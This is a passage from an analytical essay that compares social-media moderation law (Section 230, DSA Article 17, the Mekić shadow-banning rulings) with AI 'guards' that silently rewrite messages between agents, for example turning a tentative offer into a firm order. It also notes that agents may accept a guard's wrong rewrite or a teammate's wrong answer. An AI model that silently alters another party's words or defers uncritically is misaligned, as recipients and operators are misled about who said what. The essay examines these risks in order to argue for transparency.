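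A platform's liability for an edit depends less on how many words it changed than on whether the change helped make the content illegal, so its lawyers would prefer removal to rewriting. Removing a libel leaves nothing to sue over, but rewriting it can create a new libel that the platform is responsible for.

However, the test mainly protects the people a message is about, and does little for its author. Suppose a travel site changes "The hotel was not bad" to "The hotel was bad". This reverses the reviewer's opinion, but an opinion like that usually isn't libellous. If the new review breaks no law, the site doesn't need Section 230's protection, and the section gives the reviewer no right to have the "not" restored.

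A company that runs a guard on its own agent's messages gains little from Section 230 either, because those messages are its own. Section 230 matters more to a marketplace that carries other companies' messages. If the marketplace changed "We can probably take 500 units" to "We will take 500 units", it could hardly call the firm offer someone else's content, because it would have supplied the disputed word itself. Whether anyone owes money under the resulting contract is a separate question.

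### The duty to give reasons in Europe

European law gives the author more protection. Under Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022), a hosting service must give users its reasons when it restricts their content or accounts as illegal or against its terms. The duty covers removal, demotion and other limits on visibility, as well as suspension of payments, services and accounts.

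The explanation must state what the platform did, the facts it relied on, whether it used automated tools, which law or term it applied, and how the user can appeal. Where relevant, it must also state how long the restriction lasts and which countries it covers. The user must receive it by the time the restriction starts, according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*. The duty applies only if the platform has the user's contact details, and it doesn't cover deceptive high-volume commercial content (roughly, spam).

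Article 17 doesn't mention changed wording. Silently rewriting a post probably counts as removing the user's words and publishing the platform's own, so the platform would owe the user an explanation for the removal. The platform could argue, though, that it hadn't reduced the post's visibility.

The Santa Clara Principles, a voluntary code that civil society groups and academics first published in 2018 and revised in 2021, would cover a rewrite more clearly. They ask companies to publish figures on their moderation, notify affected users and offer an appeal. The duty to notify applies to any action a company takes because a user broke its rules. Companies can make exceptions, such as for spam or malware, but should state them in their published policies. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites earlier research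 that compared platforms' reports with the principles and found large gaps, including in what platforms disclosed about government requests.

Telling users about moderation decisions is useful because moderators make many mistakes, and few users could appeal a decision they didn't know about. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that users in the EU contested 165 million decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and that the platforms reversed about 30% of them. The error rate across all decisions may be lower, since users presumably appeal when they think they have a good case.

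An explanation can meet the formal requirements and still be nearly useless. Shahi, Tessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database*, analysed 1.58 billion reports that eight platforms filed around the 2024 European elections. TikTok gave such generic reasons for suspending a mass of accounts on 10 May that the researchers couldn't tell whether the suspensions were related to the elections. But LinkedIn gave a specific category for a batch of comments it restricted in September, which let the researchers connect them to election misinformation.

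A guard's notice would have the same weakness if it read only "Message altered under company policy".

### An account hidden from search

In October 2023, Danny Mekić, a legal academic in Amsterdam, criticized a proposed EU law against child sexual abuse material on X, objecting that it would lead to the scanning of hundreds of millions of people's private chats. X's automated system for detecting abuse material flagged the post and restricted his whole account. The account stopped appearing in search suggestions, and his posts disappeared from search results and from the timelines of people who didn't follow him. X didn't tell him about the restriction, which moderators call shadow banning, and he found out from other users.

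Mekić wrote to X and got an automatic reply. In January 2024, after he sued, X's lawyers told him which post had caused the restriction and that X had since found nothing wrong with it.

X argued that Article 17 didn't apply because it had limited an account and not a specific post. The Court of Amsterdam (2024) rejected this because hiding an account also hides every post in it. X also argued that it couldn't be expected to send explanations on such a scale, but the court noted that the law requires more of large platforms. It concluded that X had breached Article 17.

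Mekić's victory was limited. The court declared a breach of contract and awarded him $1.87, the share of his subscription fee that he had claimed. It also ordered X to give him an effective point of contact. But it refused to formally declare that X had acted unlawfully under Article 17, because by then he had his explanation and had not claimed any other harm.

The legal scholar Paddy Leerssen writes that, to his knowledge, this was the first ruling on shadow banning under Article 17 (Leerssen (2024), *The DSA’s first shadow banning case*). The technology blog Techdirt criticised the ruling, arguing that platforms would have to explain themselves to trolls and could no longer quietly contain malicious users. Leerssen agrees that explanations could in theory help spammers and criminals evade moderation, but he considers this a distant concern while so many users get no explanation.

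Courts have since had to decide how much detail a platform can keep secret. In a parallel case under data protection law, Mekić asked for the records X held about him, including notes from an internal moderation system called Guano. Pinsent Masons reports that a court ordered X to provide them, with a penalty of €4,000 for each day of delay. X handed over the notes with large parts blacked out.

On 14 April 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected most of these redactions. According to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026), the judges read the full notes and asked what concrete harm disclosing each section would cause. X could withhold employees' names and the exact times of automated actions, because the times might show bots how quickly its systems respond. X had to give the day of each action, and a general fear that users would evade its systems didn't justify hiding the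 rest.

An operator could apply the same test to a guard's log. It would have to name a specific risk for each item it left out. The buyer's agent could learn the rule and the day, but not exactly how long the guard took or which model it used.

### Hiding a speaker or misquoting one

Silent demotion and silent rewriting both leave people with false beliefs, but not the same ones.

| | Silent demotion | Silent rewriting |
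|---|---|---|
| What readers get | The speaker's own words, or nothing | Words the speaker didn't choose |
| What readers may wrongly believe | That the speaker has said nothing | That the speaker holds the stated position |
| What the speaker may wrongly believe | That people saw the post and ignored it | That people read the original |

Rewriting a single message is usually worse than demoting it, because the speaker may have to answer for the new words before learning that they exist. A speaker whose message is demoted can still make the same point elsewhere, and nobody will hold them to a position they never took.

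Demotion can do more damage over time, partly because it is hard to detect. Leerssen points out in *An end to shadow banning* that users can see when a platform removes a post or suspends an account, but often can't tell when it demotes them. Mekić's case was relatively easy to detect because anyone could search for his name and see that it was missing.

Suppose a user's posts get 1,000 views on average, with a standard deviation of 500, and the platform silently halves their reach. A post with 500 views is only one standard deviation below normal, which would happen by chance about one time in six if views follow a bell curve. The average of 16 posts has a standard error of

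> 500 / √16 = 125

so a drop of 500 views is now four standard errors, which is strong evidence. The user has to publish 16 posts to a reduced audience to get it, and even then can't rule out that people have simply lost interest. On a public site, the same user could discover a rewrite by looking at one post, as Reddit's users did.

Courts have begun to treat undisclosed demotion as a serious harm. Leerssen mentions a Belgian decision that awarded Tom Vandendriessche, a member of the European Parliament, about €27,000 from Meta for wrongfully limiting his visibility without disclosing it. That case rested on data protection law and predated the Digital Services Act.

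Agents may find it easier to detect a missing message than a changed one. If a guard silently drops the buyer's offer, the buyer may lose its March delivery, but it owes nothing, and its agent can notice that no answer has come and ask why. If the guard turns the offer into a firm order, the supplier's agent promptly replies "Confirmed", and the buyer's agent may see nothing unusual. A sending agent normally can't see the delivered text, so it can't make the simple check that exposed Huffman's edits.

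### Suggesting new words to the sender

A platform can ask an author to reconsider a post instead of changing it. Twitter tested this by prompting users who were about to post something offensive, without suggesting new wording. In the trial, which Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico published in 2022, users who saw the prompt posted 6% fewer offensive tweets than a control group. Some of the reduction came from tweets they later wrote without a prompt.

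An AI can also draft the alternative. In a 2023 field experiment, more than 1,500 Americans discussed gun regulation online with someone who disagreed with them. In some conversations, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, suggested more courteous ways to phrase one person's messages before that person sent them. The writer could send a suggestion, edit it or keep the original, and chose a suggestion about two-thirds of the time. The suggestions did not change people's opinions on gun policy, but they increased democratic reciprocity, roughly the willingness to respect an opponent's right to their views. The effect was clearest for the other person.

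These results suggest that rewriting can keep much of its benefit when the author has to consent to it. They are less informative about messages like the buyer's, because an argument about guns can be made politer without changing the writer's position, while a confidential price has to be removed. If the writer can choose to send the original, the secret can still leak, so a guard would have to suggest a rewrite and also refuse to deliver the original, as in the systems where agents revise their own messages.

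An agent's consent also means less than a person's. The people in the gun experiment rejected about a third of the suggestions, so accepting the rest was probably a real choice. An agent may approve whatever a guard proposes, just as agents often adopt a teammate's wrong answer. An operator could test for this by occasionally proposing a rewrite that wrongly changes "can probably" to "will" and counting how often the agent objects.

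Even when the author approves a rewrite, someone who receives a courteous message can't tell whether the author is courteous or merely accepted a suggestion. A supplier could therefore still overrate an agent whose drafts needed fixing.

### Which reasons for restraint apply to guards

The most familiar objection to rewriting a person's post is that people have a right to speak for themselves. A company's purchasing software has no such right against the company, and neither Article 17 nor the Santa Clara Principles were written for such software.

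This changes when an agent speaks for someone other than the guard's operator. If a marketplace rewrote offers from the buyer's company, the company could complain much as Reddit's users complained about Huffman. A person who uses an agent to write to a landlord or an employer has an even stronger complaint, since the recipient may never see anything else from them.

The comparison holds better for readers' interests. Trump supporters who read the altered comments had a reason to care who was insulting whom, whether or not the commenters had any right to post on Reddit. The supplier has a similar reason to care who made the offer firm.

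A reliable record is also still valuable, even within one company. An engineer investigating a failed task needs to know which agent wrote which words, just as a court needs to know whether a Reddit user wrote a comment.

The risk of mistakes is probably the best general reason not to rewrite. X's system mistook an argument about a law against child abuse material for a sign of the material itself. A guard could similarly mistake a discussion of bid confidentiality for a leaked bid. If the guard blocks the message, someone may notice the gap and complain, but a fluent rewrite makes the mistake look like ordinary work, so nobody has a reason to appeal.

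Of the moderators' measures, a guard could most usefully copy labels, at least for messages that contain no secret. If an agent makes a doubtful claim, the guard can deliver the exact words with a note that it couldn't confirm them. The recipient then has both the sender's position and the guard's objection, and can tell them apart. A label can't hide a secret such as the $11.50, but the guard can replace it with a visible placeholder, the nearest equivalent of a moderator's removal notice.
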